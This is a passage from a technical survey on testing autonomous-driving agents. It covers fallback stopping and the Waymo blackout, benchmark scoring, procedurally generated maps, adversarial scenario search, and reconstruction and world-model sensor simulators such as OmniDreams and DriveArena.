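*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a program that checks each plan before the car follows it. If the program rejects every plan, a vision-language model chooses another manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, passing the obstacle or reversing. This raised the Fail2Drive scores of all three agents tested, mainly by preventing collisions, though some drives ended with the car stopped because the program found no acceptable manoeuvre. The developers had also trained extra detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles, so the checks alone don't explain the improvement.

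### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights on major roads. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

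Videos showed several Waymo robotaxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing during a power outage in San Francisco (Mijares Torres, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, 2025). Some blocked junctions (Fortune, *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout*, 2025). Waymo suspended its service and resumed it on Sunday evening. Mobile networks had also failed, and *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) raised the possibility that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake or fire.

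The cars evidently noticed that something was unusual, and they usually got through. The fallback of asking staff for help was the weak point, because it relied on few cars needing help at the same time. If staff could answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrived, 150 requests would be waiting after half an hour, and the next car to ask would wait seven and a half minutes. A stop that causes little trouble on an ordinary day could then block a junction. Waymo has not said how many cars stalled, so outsiders can't compare the stalls with the 7,000 successful crossings.

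Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also means that people check fewer of the cars' decisions. As with its recalls over floods and construction zones, the company updated the whole fleet after the event.

### Scoring a justified stop

Existing scores treat stopping inconsistently. CARLA's Success Rate counts a safe stop that ends the drive as a failure, just like a crash. On NAVSIM, a plan that makes no progress but passes every other check can still score (5 + 2) / 12, or 58.3 out of 100, so an agent that always stands still could do fairly well.

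A benchmark could instead give 1 point for finishing a route, 0 for stopping safely and −4 for a failure such as a collision. The table shows how three invented agents would score on 100 routes under this rule.

| Agent | Finished | Safe stops | Failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Never stops | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Stops when unsure | 76 | 19 | 5 | 56 |

With these values, driving on is worthwhile only if the agent has more than an 80% chance of success. The penalty of 4 is far too small for a real crash, and a penalty of 99 would raise the required chance to 99%. The rule gives no points for stopping, so a weak agent can't earn points by giving up everywhere.

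Sometimes an agent should stop, as on the completely blocked roads in Fail2Drive, where agents failed to do so. Fail2Drive pairs each of these routes with the same road left open, so it could give a point only if the agent waits at the blockage and drives normally when the road is open. An agent that always stops would get no points. The benchmark should also require the agent to continue once the road is clear, and deduct points for waiting inside a junction.

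On a difficult but passable road, testers can use a simulator to check whether a stop was needed. They can return the car to the moment before the stop, switch the fallback off and let the agent drive on, repeating this several times. If the agent nearly always gets through, the stop was unnecessary.

Testers can also report how the failure rate changes as an agent rejects more scenes. Advani and colleagues do this for VAD, which failed in 31.4% of frames. When their best monitor rejected the 20% it rated riskiest, VAD failed in 17.1% of the rest. Rejecting frames at random would have left the rate at about 31.4%, and a perfect monitor would have lowered it to 14.2%. An agent that rejects every frame has none left to score, so testers have to report the share of frames it keeps alongside its failure rate.

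None of these scores would have revealed the problem in San Francisco, because they measure each car separately. In a comment on the power cut, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others and that particular cars might have to be moved first to clear them. A benchmark could simulate this by putting many copies of the agent in one town, turning off all the traffic lights and limiting how many requests for help the staff can answer per minute.

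## Roads and scenarios generated by program

Building towns by hand, as CARLA's artists did, is too slow to supply a town the agent has never trained in for every test. Procedural generation builds roads and traffic automatically from rules and random draws. It can supply any number of new maps, but all the maps from one program follow the same rules.

### How PGDrive builds a map

*Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGDrive, a simulator that assembles maps from seven types of road block: straight road, curve, ramp, fork (where the road gains or loses lanes), roundabout, T-junction and four-way junction. Each type has its own parameters, such as length, curvature, radius or number of lanes, and each parameter has a permitted range. Blocks connect at sockets, which are short straight pieces of road. A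 T-junction has three sockets and a roundabout has four.

The program builds a map one block at a time:

1. It picks one of the seven types at random, with equal probability, and draws the block's parameters.
2. It picks a socket on the new block and one on the existing map, and rotates the new block so that the two line up.
3. It checks whether any lane of the new block crosses a lane already on the map. If so, it discards the block and draws another.
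4. If a set number of draws fail in a row, it removes the last block it added and tries a different one there.
5. When the map has the required number of blocks, it adds traffic.

The number of other vehicles depends on the traffic density D, which PGDrive measures in vehicles per lane per 10 metres:

number of vehicles = D × L × X / 10

L is the total length of road in metres and X is the average number of lanes. Each vehicle gets a random starting point, destination, type and target speed, and an aggressive or cautious driving style. It then follows a rule-based driver model.

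Suppose a map needs three blocks. The program first draws a straight road 100 metres long and then a 100-metre curve that turns the road back on itself. Next it draws a roundabout, but discards it because one of its exits would cross the first road. It then draws another 100-metre straight road, which runs parallel to the first and fits. With three lanes and a density of 0.1, the default in Li and colleagues' experiments, the map gets 0.1 × 300 × 3 / 10, or 9 vehicles.

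All the random draws start from a number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same scene, so a tester can keep training and test maps apart by giving them different seeds.

### How many training maps an agent needs

An agent that trains on a single generated map does much worse on new ones. Li, Peng and colleagues trained agents on seven sets of between 1 and 1,000 maps and tested them all on the same unseen maps. The agents learned by reinforcement learning from simulated laser measurements and the positions of the four nearest vehicles, without camera images. As the number of training maps grew, success on the unseen maps rose until it matched success on the training maps. The paper shows the success rates only as curves.

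The agents also needed practice with joined blocks. One agent trained on 100 maps of three blocks each and another on 300 maps of a single block, so both practised on 300 blocks. Both solved their training maps, but the agent trained on single blocks did worse on new three-block maps, possibly because a single-block map always starts the car in a good position. On a longer map, the car may leave a roundabout too fast or in the wrong lane for the ramp that follows.

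*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reported a similar result on a larger scale, using between 100 and 100,000 recorded street scenes from Waymo's public motion dataset. In self-play, copies of the same agent control the vehicles in a scene and learn together. With 10,000 or more training scenes, performance did not differ significantly between familiar and unseen scenes. Agents trained on 10,000 scenes reached their goals 99.81% of the time on 10,000 unseen ones, with a collision rate of 0.44%.

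No number of maps is enough for every task. In OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, agents trained to find their way through 20,000 randomly generated mazes still did considerably worse on new ones. Driving along a marked route is easier in this respect, because the agent doesn't have to explore.

### Towns from real street maps

*Real2sim* (2020) presented a pipeline that builds towns for driving simulators from real street layouts in OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. The paper argued that existing benchmarks didn't let researchers compare agents properly in unfamiliar conditions, partly because recording real drives is expensive and simulators offered too few tools.

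CARLA can now convert OpenStreetMap street data to OpenDRIVE, a standard file format for road networks. According to CARLA's *Generate maps with OpenStreetMap*, the tester loads the data for an area and chooses which types of road to keep, from motorways to residential streets. OpenStreetMap can also record which junctions have traffic lights, but the tester has to turn this option on before the conversion.

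The converted file describes roads, which is enough for an agent that receives a map and object positions. An agent that uses cameras also needs buildings, trees and parked cars in the scene. Some newer methods learn to generate whole cities from aerial images and map data, but they give the tester less control over the exact road geometry and can't model complex structures such as tunnels. Testers can instead render camera views from recorded drives, which avoids modeling a town by hand.

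Street data contain no traffic either. *TerraZero* (2026) generates it on real maps, turning one recorded map into thousands of scenarios. In its default mode, the program places road users at random. It rejects a position if the road user would collide with something, break a traffic rule or be unable to reach a goal far enough away. The number of road users is also random, and a scene can be more crowded than any real one in the data. *TerraZero* uses these scenes for training, but a tester could generate held-out scenes in the same way.

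### What generation adds to a fixed list of towns

A generator can produce unseen maps whenever a tester needs them. This can prevent the overuse that weakened Town 2 as a test, but only if the test maps change. PGDrive reserves seeds 0 to 199 for a test set that stays the same in all experiments, so researchers can overuse those 200 maps too. It also provides 800 validation maps, which are the right ones for choosing between designs. For a stricter test, an organiser could draw new seeds after all the agents were finished. Older agents would then have to drive the new maps too, because one set may be harder than another.

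A generator can also change one factor and keep everything else the same. Gerstenecker and colleagues designed the changes in Fail2Drive's 100 pairs of routes by hand. A generator can produce a thousand such pairs by building each map twice, for instance once with light traffic and once with heavy traffic.

Li, Peng and colleagues used this to study traffic density. They trained one agent only at a density of 0.1 and another at densities that varied between 0 and 0.4. The second agent did better at every density tested, including 0.5 and 0.6, which neither agent had trained on. This suggests that varying a factor in training helps an agent somewhat beyond the range it trained on.

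With enough maps, a tester can measure small differences between agents. Suppose one agent succeeds on 80% of maps and another on 82%. If each drives its own random set of n maps, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18) / n)

If each agent drives 100 different maps, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, which is too wide to show which agent is better. Reducing it to two points takes about 3,000 maps per agent. Fewer maps are needed if both agents drive the same ones, because a hard map then affects both. If the first agent succeeds where the second fails on 4% of the maps, and the reverse happens on 6%, about 960 shared maps are enough for a two-point margin.

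### Searching for scenes that make an agent fail

Random sampling finds rare failures slowly. Suppose an agent brakes too late in one in every 1,000 possible cut-ins. A random sample of 1,000 would contain one such case on average. A search program measures how close each run came to a collision and tries variations of the closest ones, so it might find 50 failures in the same number of runs. The developer gets more failures to study from the search, but only the random sample gives a rough estimate of the failure rate among the generated cut-ins.

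Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *SafeBench*, compared four ways of generating dangerous scenes in CARLA. They applied them to eight situations from NHTSA's list of common events before crashes:

- an obstacle on a straight road
- an obstacle while turning
- a lane change
- passing another vehicle
- another vehicle running a red light
- a left turn across oncoming traffic
- a right turn
- negotiating a crossing

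Each situation has ten routes, which differ in features such as the number of lanes and the type of junction. The four methods are:

| Method | What it changes | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-collide | Starting positions and headings of other road users | Reinforcement learning, with collisions as the aim |
| AdvSim | Paths of surrounding vehicles | Bayesian optimisation, which uses past runs to pick the next one |
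| Carla Scenario Generator | Parameters of a rule-based scene | Grid search over the possible values |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | Paths, within explicit constraints | Particle swarm, in which many candidates move towards the best ones found |

The first two methods sometimes produce scenes that break traffic rules or physical laws, so Xu and colleagues added two methods that use knowledge of those rules and laws. The methods generated 3,140 scenes. Xu and colleagues ran four simple reinforcement-learning agents on them and kept the 2,352 scenes in which at least two agents collided. The next table compares the four agents on ordinary scenes and on the selected ones. The overall score combines ten measures of safety, progress and driving style, and higher is better.

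| Agent | Score, ordinary scenes | Score, selected scenes | Collision rate, selected scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 | 82.9 |
| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 | 78.3 |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 | 60.3 |
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 | 78.0 |

SAC was best on ordinary scenes and worst on the selected dangerous ones. Xu and colleagues see a trade-off in which agents that do well in ordinary scenes usually fail in dangerous ones, but four agents are too few to establish that. DDPG was by far the worst on ordinary scenes and did no better than SAC on the dangerous ones, so the evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from PPO.

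SAC may also have been at a disadvantage because of how the scenes were made. At least one of the four methods searched for failures by running against a separately trained SAC agent, so it may have found scenes that SAC agents handle especially badly. The collision rates are high partly because Xu and colleagues chose scenes in which these same agents had crashed.

Some of the crashes may also have been unavoidable for these agents. In this comparison, each agent received only four values: the distance to the next route point, two speeds and a signal for a vehicle in front. These values contain almost no information about a car approaching from the side, which an agent needs when another driver runs a red light. A search should therefore include a solvability check like Fail2Drive's, using an expert with the same information as the tested agent.

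### Scenarios written by language models

A search like those in SafeBench changes the numbers in a scene that someone has already designed. A language model can also design the scene. The tester might ask for a cyclist who swerves around a van parked in the cycle lane. The model then writes a script that specifies where the van and the cyclist start, how fast the cyclist rides and how close the ego vehicle must get before the cyclist swerves. A conventional program checks that the script runs, and a search can vary its distances and speeds.

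The main advantage of using a language model to write scenarios is that it can propose situations the tester didn't think of. But a script can run without errors and still not produce the situation it describes. If the cyclist swerves only after the ego vehicle has gone past, the agent passes without having been tested on the swerve. The tester therefore has to check in each run that the intended event happened while the agent could still react to it. The model is also limited to what the simulator contains, so it can't write a useful test of a flooded underpass if the simulator has no standing water.

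### Whether a new seed is a new kind of map

The main objection to generated tests is that a new seed only produces another map of the same kind. The standard test in *Environments*, part of the documentation for MetaDrive (PGDrive's successor), trains an agent on one set of generated scenarios and tests it on another. Both sets come from the same program and use the same block types, so the test is in-distribution even though its maps are new to the agent.

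A three-block map can have only 343 (7 × 7 × 7) sequences of block types. If all sequences were equally likely, 100 training maps would include a given test map's sequence about 25% of the time, and 1,000 training maps would include it about 95% of the time. An agent trained on 1,000 maps has therefore usually practised the test map's sequence, though with different lengths and curvatures. Matching scores on training and test maps show that the agent hasn't memorised individual maps, but they are not evidence of how it would drive on roads that the program can't build.

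Results on real streets support the objection. In *MetaDrive*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) trained agents on growing numbers of generated maps and tested them on recorded scenes from Waymo. More maps did not improve success on the real scenes. They then made five training sets of 100 scenes each, in which real scenes made up 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100%. Agents trained on a higher share of real scenes did better on unseen real ones. MetaDrive's generated scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists, which is one obvious difference from a real street.

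The same agents, trained on generated maps, performed surprisingly well on recorded scenes from Argoverse, another public dataset. Li, Peng and colleagues suggest that this was because the generated maps, with dense traffic and three blocks each, were harder than the recordings. A generated map can therefore be good practice for real streets without looking like them, but a tester can't assume that it will be.

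The clearest test of the objection used a small wheeled robot rather than a car. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) used four map generators. The first scatters obstacles over an open space, the second makes mazes, the third joins random points into a network of passages, and the fourth assembles tiles into layouts such as warehouses and caverns. The researchers trained one agent on each generator and a fifth on all four, then tested every agent on 1,000 new maps from each generator. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs. Bold type marks results on new maps from the agent's own generator.

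| Trained on | Open space | Maze | Passages | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | **99.5** | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| Maze | 84.6 | **75.1** | 65.5 | 41.9 |
| Passages | 93.6 | 50.9 | **96.9** | 80.4 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | **93.4** |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

The agent trained in open spaces succeeded on 99.5% of new open spaces and 3.3% of mazes. A tester with only the open-space generator would have thought that the agent could navigate almost perfectly. Mazes are harder for every agent, but the agent trained on all four generators succeeded on 76.7% of them, so difficulty explains only a small part of the failure.

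Training on varied maps helped more than training on harder ones. The maze agent did poorly on the tile layouts, running out of time on 40.7% of them. Jestel and colleagues found that it drove at a speed suited to corridors and sometimes circled the goal without reaching it. The tile generator produces the widest range of layouts, and the agent trained on it did best of the four specialists on average. With the same total amount of training, the agent trained on all the map types either beat each specialist on that specialist's own type or came within half a point of it.

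The agent in the last row had trained on all four kinds of layout, so its result doesn't show that varied training prepares an agent for a new kind. To test that, Jestel and colleagues would have to train an agent on three of the generators and test it on the fourth. Their robot also didn't have to handle traffic, lanes or right of way, so the size of the drop doesn't apply to cars.

A tester could run the equivalent experiment on driving agents in PGDrive by withholding one type of block. One agent would train on maps made from all seven types and another on the same number of maps without roundabouts. Both would then drive new maps with roundabouts. If the first succeeded on 85% and the second on 50%, the lack of practice with roundabouts would account for the 35-point difference. Testing the second agent on new maps without roundabouts would show whether it drives well on familiar blocks.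 Repeating the experiment for each type would show which ones an agent can handle without practice.

Li, Peng and colleagues did not run this experiment. The roundabout test in CARNOVEL comes close, but no agent in that comparison had trained on roundabouts, so the agents may have failed partly because roundabouts are difficult.

A generator can produce a new kind of map if the tester withholds a block type from training or sets a parameter, such as traffic density, beyond the training range. It can't produce anything that its programmers left out. For example, a tester could withhold PGDrive's roundabout block from training, but no seed will make PGDrive generate a level crossing or a flooded road.

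## Sensor views generated from recordings or by world models

Testing a camera-based agent on new roads requires realistic images of those roads, which a generated map doesn't include. Artists can model the streets by hand, as they did for CARLA, but the images look artificial. Two newer methods start from video of real driving. Reconstruction fits a three-dimensional scene to one recorded drive and renders the view from wherever the car goes. A world model learns from many hours of video and generates the next camera images.

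### From the agent's action to the next image

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source driving simulator, can use either method, because the program that produces the images is separate from the rest. Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, connected it to OmniDreams, a world model. One cycle of the closed loop then works as follows:

1. The agent receives the latest camera images and plans a path for the next few seconds.
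2. AlpaSim works out where the car goes if it follows the plan, and a traffic program moves the other road users.
3. A renderer draws a simple layout of the new situation as each camera would see it, with coloured lines for lanes and crossings and shaded boxes for road users.
4. OmniDreams generates images that match the layout and continue the previous images.
5. The agent receives the new images and plans again.

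Suppose the agent moves half a metre to the left to pass a parked van. The van's box moves to the right in the layout, and the world model generates a van at the new position. With a reconstructed scene, the renderer needs no layout. It moves its virtual camera half a metre to the left and computes how the van looks from there.

With either method, the simulator detects collisions from the positions of the road users, not from the images. An agent can therefore lose points for hitting a pedestrian who was missing from the image or too blurred to recognise.

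### How Gaussian splatting rebuilds a street

Gaussian splatting represents a street as many small, soft-edged ellipsoids called Gaussians, each with a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. A program renders them from a viewpoint where the recording car captured an image, compares the result with that image, and adjusts the Gaussians to reduce the difference. It repeats this over all the recorded images until the rendered street looks like the real one.

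To compute a pixel, the renderer goes through the Gaussians that cover it, from front to back, and adds up their colours:

pixel colour = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

Here c is a Gaussian's colour and α is its opacity at that pixel. If a red Gaussian from a brake light has an opacity of 0.8 and a grey one from the road behind it has an opacity of 0.9, the pixel is 80% red and 18% grey, and everything further back contributes at most 2% in total.

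A vehicle that moved during the recording gets its own set of Gaussians, so the tester can delete the vehicle or send it along another path. This works well for cars, which keep their shape, but less well for pedestrians, whose limbs move. The weather and light are also hard to change because they are part of the recorded colours. A sunny recording doesn't show where puddles would form or how headlights would reflect in them.

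### Why the images get worse away from the recorded path

A recording doesn't show what was hidden from its cameras. If a van blocked the view of a driveway throughout the drive, the reconstructed scene has no Gaussians for the driveway, and images rendered from a different path show a hole or a smear there.

Errors in distance also become visible when the camera moves sideways. Suppose a signpost stands 10 metres straight ahead, but the program has placed it at 12 metres. It looks right from the recorded position because its direction is correct. In an image 1,280 pixels wide that covers 120 degrees, moving the camera 20 centimetres to the side puts the signpost about one pixel from its correct position, and moving it two metres puts the signpost about 12 pixels off. The recording gives only weak evidence of the true distance, because things near the direction of travel hardly shift in the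 image as the car approaches them. Lidar measurements help where the laser hit the object.

Basant and colleagues measured the loss of quality using drives from closed-loop tests. They rendered each drive with both OmniDreams and NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction software, and grouped the videos by average distance from the recorded path. They used the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real videos are more alike. The two systems had similar FVDs near the recorded path. Further away, NuRec's FVD rose steeply, while OmniDreams's stayed much more stable.

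However, a low FVD only means the videos look like real driving. OmniDreams can fill the space behind the van with a convincing driveway even if the real street has a wall there. This may not matter for a test of general driving skill, but it does if the tester wants to know how the agent would have driven on that street.

### NeuroNCAP, HUGSIM and AlpaSim

NeuroNCAP stages near-collisions in reconstructed streets. It renders the streets with a neural radiance field, which stores the scene in a neural network instead of a set of Gaussians. The tester adds a vehicle that is stopped in the lane, comes from the side or approaches head-on. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, UniAD without an emergency monitor collided in nearly two-thirds of the drives, and far more often with an oncoming vehicle than with a stationary one.

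Images reconstructed from a recorded drive are more reliable for testing braking than swerving. An agent that brakes for a stationary car stays on the recorded path, where the reconstruction is best. To avoid an oncoming car, it may have to leave that path, and the images then get worse during the manoeuvre. The worse images don't excuse an agent that never reacts, since it first sees the other car from the recorded path.

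HUGSIM uses Gaussian splatting. Testers can add vehicles and change how a drive starts, as Gao and colleagues did for LaWanle. They shifted the car sideways by only half a metre, so it stayed near the recorded path.

AlpaSim normally uses NuRec, which is also based on Gaussian splatting. The tester can change the ego vehicle's path and the behaviour of other road users. Basant and colleagues used it to compare two NVIDIA agents on 574 scenes of 20 seconds each. Alpamayo 1.5, which has about 10 billion parameters, collided in 6.9% of drives. A smaller agent they built from OmniDreams, with about 2 billion parameters, collided in 4.2%.

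Most of the difference comes from collisions at the rear of the ego vehicle, which fell from 5.3% to 3.0%. Frontal collisions fell only from 1.0% to 0.9%. If the cars behind repeat their recorded movements, they can't brake when the ego vehicle drives more slowly than the human driver did, so some of the rear collisions may be due more to the simulated traffic than to the agent's driving.

AlpaSim's usual scoring counts a collision or a departure from the road only if the ego vehicle is within four metres of the recorded path. This limits the score to places where the images are fairly reliable. But if an agent drifts five metres from the path and then hits a wall, the collision isn't counted, so the tester also needs to know how often agents go beyond the four-metre limit.

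### DriveArena, an early world-model simulator

*DRIVEARENA* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) combines a conventional traffic simulator with an image generator. The traffic simulator loads streets from OpenStreetMap, moves the vehicles and detects collisions. The image generator turns each new layout into views from six cameras and adds the buildings and trees that a converted street map lacks, so nobody has to model them.

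The generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. It learned to do this from 700 nuScenes scenes. The layout, a text description and the previous images guide the result. A tester can choose the weather, time of day and style of street. In one demonstration, Yang and colleagues generated the same 30-second drive in four kinds of weather and light, with the roads and vehicles unchanged.

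The simulation can run indefinitely, but it supplies new images only every half second of simulated time. The generator produces images of 224 by 400 pixels, which a separate program enlarges to the 900 by 1,600 that UniAD expects.

Yang and colleagues first tested UniAD by replacing the real nuScenes images with generated ones of the same scenes. Its PDMS, which they report on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.910 to 0.902, but its overall object detection score fell from 49.9 to 30.0. The generated images were therefore worse than the small drop in PDMS suggests. UniAD could still plan well because it relies heavily on the car's own motion, the shortcut that earlier tests on nuScenes had revealed.

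With DriveArena's own roads and traffic, the PDMS fell to 0.636, although the traffic simulator was still driving the car. When UniAD drove, it completed only 13.7% of the route on average and usually failed at the first turn. The test used only four routes, two in Boston and two in Singapore. Poor images may have contributed, but UniAD also failed most of LaWanle's turns in two of the three reconstruction-based simulators. The result is therefore plausible, though DriveArena alone can't show how much of the failure was due to UniAD.

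### OmniDreams

NVIDIA built OmniDreams by further training Cosmos, a general video model, on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. OmniDreams needs one real image to start, then generates each new set of images from the layout, a text description and its memory of recent images.

A tester can use the text to change the weather, light and time of day, and the layout to change the roads and how other road users move. Unusual objects are harder to add, because a strange animal edited into the first image has no box in the layout, so the two inputs contradict each other. Basant and colleagues therefore trained a version with some of the boxes for moving objects removed, so that it learned to continue an object's motion from the images alone. They show examples but don't measure how realistic that motion is.

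OmniDreams can generate images faster than real time, but it needs expensive hardware. The recordings have 30 images per second. One GB300, a data-centre processor, generates 68 images per second for a single camera, but only 12 per second for each camera when there are four. Using 16 processors raises the four-camera rate to 105 per second for each camera.

The model generates images in groups, which delays the agent's reactions. The four-camera version produces 16 images at a time, covering 533 milliseconds. The simulator has to set the movements of the ego vehicle and all other road users for this period before the model generates the images. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7.4 metres before the agent can change its plan. If a pedestrian steps out at the start of a group, the agent can't respond until the next one. An agent that normally plans ten times a second therefore reacts later in this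 simulator than it would on a road.

### Image quality over longer drives

World models, like driving agents trained by imitation, compound their own errors. *HorizonDrive* (2026), a paper on generating longer drives, explains that a model usually learns to continue real images but later has to continue images it generated itself. Small flaws then grow until buildings change shape or the road no longer makes sense.

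HorizonDrive trains its model to recover from its own errors, using a method similar to DAgger. The model generates a long sequence and then learns to produce the recorded continuation from its own flawed images. The paper reports an FVD 37% lower than the best comparable method on nuScenes. However, nuScenes recordings last only about 20 seconds, and for drives of a minute or more the paper provides demonstrations but no measurements.

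Basant and colleagues also trained OmniDreams on its own output, but the video quality still falls during a drive. Its FVD rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 between 15 and 20 seconds. After an earlier training stage, the figures were 109.3 and 409.2, so the additional training slowed the decline. They say that the quality remains decent after several minutes, but they measured only the first 20 seconds.

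An agent that fails late in a drive may therefore have received worse images than at the start. A tester can check this by placing the same event early in some drives and late in others. If the agent stops for a pedestrian who appears three seconds into a drive but not for one who appears after 18 seconds, the images may be the cause.

Objects can also change appearance while out of view, because the four-camera version of the model uses only the latest 32 images, or about one second, and the first image of the drive. If a lorry hides a parked car for several seconds, the car may reappear in another colour. The layout keeps the car's position, so the agent still has to avoid it, but a building or a tree has no box in the layout and could change completely.

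### The same agents in OmniDreams and NuRec

For a world model to replace reconstruction, agents should do about as well in either kind of simulator. Basant and colleagues ran four agents through 501 scenes in AlpaSim, once with images from NuRec and once with images from OmniDreams. One was their own agent built from OmniDreams, and the others were Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras. The agents ranked in the same order in both simulators when collisions and departures from the road were counted together. The OmniDreams agent was best, and Alpamayo did worse with fewer cameras.

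The evidence supports a narrower claim than Basant and colleagues' conclusion that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world. Three of the four agents are the same network with different numbers of cameras, and it isn't surprising that the network drives worse with fewer cameras. The test also included only incidents within four metres of the recorded path, where the two kinds of image look most alike, so it provides little evidence about drives that go further from the path, where a world model should have its main advantage. Basant and colleagues didn't compare either simulator's results with real drives by the same agents.

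### The Waymo World Model

The Decoder describes three ways to control Waymo's world model. An engineer can change the car's actions, for instance to see what would have happened if it had taken another route. The engineer can also change the road layout, traffic lights and other road users, or use text to change the weather and time of day. The model can also turn a dashcam or phone video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

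Waymo claims that its world model stays realistic on new routes where Gaussian splatting breaks down. Waymo also has a smaller version for longer scenes, such as two cars negotiating a narrow lane, and says this version needs far less computation. Waymo has released only demonstrations of the model, so outsiders can't tell whether the lidar and camera data it generates agree closely enough for a fair test.

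### X-World 1.6

Some newer systems use recordings to keep a world model's views closer to a real place. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), the Chinese carmaker XPeng describes a model that generates views for seven cameras. A tester can set the car's motion, other road users, lanes, road markings, traffic lights and weather. Some versions also receive images of the real street, a cloud of measured points or a Gaussian-splatting reconstruction. The reconstruction shows where buildings and guardrails are, while the world model generates traffic and fills in what the recording missed.

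To train this combination, XPeng rendered reconstructed streets along paths that the recording car had not taken. The model learned to turn these imperfect images into the real video from the original path, using about a million such pairs. At test time, it can use a reconstruction from one path to generate the view from another.

X-World can generate drives of more than 30 seconds, but it may not redraw something correctly after it has been out of sight for a long time. It is also slow. On a computer with four processors running 12 drives at once, each new set of seven images took about nine seconds on average, even without the additional street data. At ten sets per simulated second, a 30-second drive would take about 45 minutes. The simulation can be paused while the images are generated, so the delay needn't affect how the agent drives, but it limits how many tests a developer can run.

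XPeng has published some results from testing its simulator, X-World, with driving agents, but they only compare version 1.6 with version 1.0. One test gave an agent real and generated videos of the same drives and measured the distance between the endpoints it planned from each. The average distance was 20.9% smaller with version 1.6. Another test replayed cases in which an agent had failed. Reviewers judged that version 1.6 reproduced the failure better in 19% of cases, about as well in 77.4% and worse in 3.6%. XPeng doesn't give the distances themselves or the share of failures that each version reproduced, so the results show that X-World has improved but not how reliable it is.

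### ZYT-World

*ZYT-World* (2026), by the ZYT AI Team, describes a model for a production car with seven cameras, four of which have fisheye lenses covering more than 180 degrees. The tester can edit the ego vehicle's motion, the boxes for other road users and the colour of traffic lights. The model learns weather and light from the images and uses text only to identify the camera, so the tester can't control the weather with text.

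It produces four sets of images per second on two processors. The training clips have ten sets per second, so generating a 30-second drive at that rate would take about 75 seconds. The paper shows 30-second drives and says the same process can continue for minutes. To reach this speed, the developers cut the noise-removal steps from 40 to one, which made objects harder to recognise. A score for how closely a detector's results on generated videos match its results on real ones fell from 0.71 to 0.58 out of 1.

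ZYT-World has an optional memory for places it has seen before. Like XPeng, its developers trained the memory with nearly a million pairs of reconstructed and real drives through the same streets. In their examples, the memory makes signs and parked cars look more like the originals when the car returns on a different path. They have not published results for any driving agent, and they note that their image measurements can't replace testing one.

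ZYT-World's developers deliberately kept rare conditions when they reduced the number of ordinary clips in its training data, but rain, fog and snow together still make up only about 6.3% of the data. With so few examples to learn from, a world model may be least accurate in the conditions testers most want to generate.

### Cleaning up reconstructed images

A world model can also repair images rendered from a reconstruction. Basant and colleagues trained a version of OmniDreams to start from a damaged NuRec image instead of random noise and to remove blurred areas and floating fragments. The world model makes the image look real while the reconstruction preserves the street's geometry.

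The repair can't recover information that was never recorded. If a cyclist was hidden behind a van during the original drive, the repair has no basis for showing one. The repair may also turn a smear into a sharp object that was never there. A flawless-looking image can then mislead testers more than one with an obvious hole, so they should keep the unrepaired rendering and check it when an agent fails.

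### Comparing the three kinds of simulator

| | Hand-built simulator | Reconstruction | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Anything that artists and programmers have modelled | New paths and traffic in a recorded street | New streets, weather and objects, within the limits of what the model has learned |
| Realism | Artificial appearance, consistent geometry | Very realistic near the recorded path, worse further away | Realistic at first, but quality can decline and details can change |
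| Control | Exact control of objects, weather and light | Exact control of vehicle positions, little control of weather and light | Broad control through text and layout, but the images may not follow it exactly |
| Repeatability | High if the traffic uses the same random draws | High, because the same scene and camera position give the same image | Requires the same random noise, and one edit can also affect other details |
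| Cost | Expensive to build, cheap to run | Requires a recording and a separate fit for each scene, cheap to run | Expensive to train and run, but little work for each new scene |

The best method depends on what the tester wants to change. Reconstruction works well for adding a new vehicle to a familiar street, because the tester can leave the rest of the scene unchanged. A hand-built simulator is better for a fully blocked road with a detour through side streets, since the agent may drive far from any recorded path. Only a world model can readily turn a real sunny street into a snowy one.

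Paired routes are harder to make with a world model. When a tester changes "sunny" to "snow" in the text, the road, traffic and buildings should stay the same. Basant and colleagues show examples in which they do, but don't measure how often an edit changes something else. The random noise can also affect the result, so one sunny drive and one snowy drive aren't enough to isolate the effect of snow.

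The tester can instead generate each version 20 times with different noise, keeping the layout and starting position the same. If the agent fails three times in sunshine and 11 times in snow, random noise alone would rarely produce such a large difference. If it fails seven times in sunshine and nine times in snow, the difference could easily be due to chance. Running a detector on the images from the failed drives would show whether the agent could have recognised the obstacles in the layout.

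## When a failure in a generated environment counts as evidence

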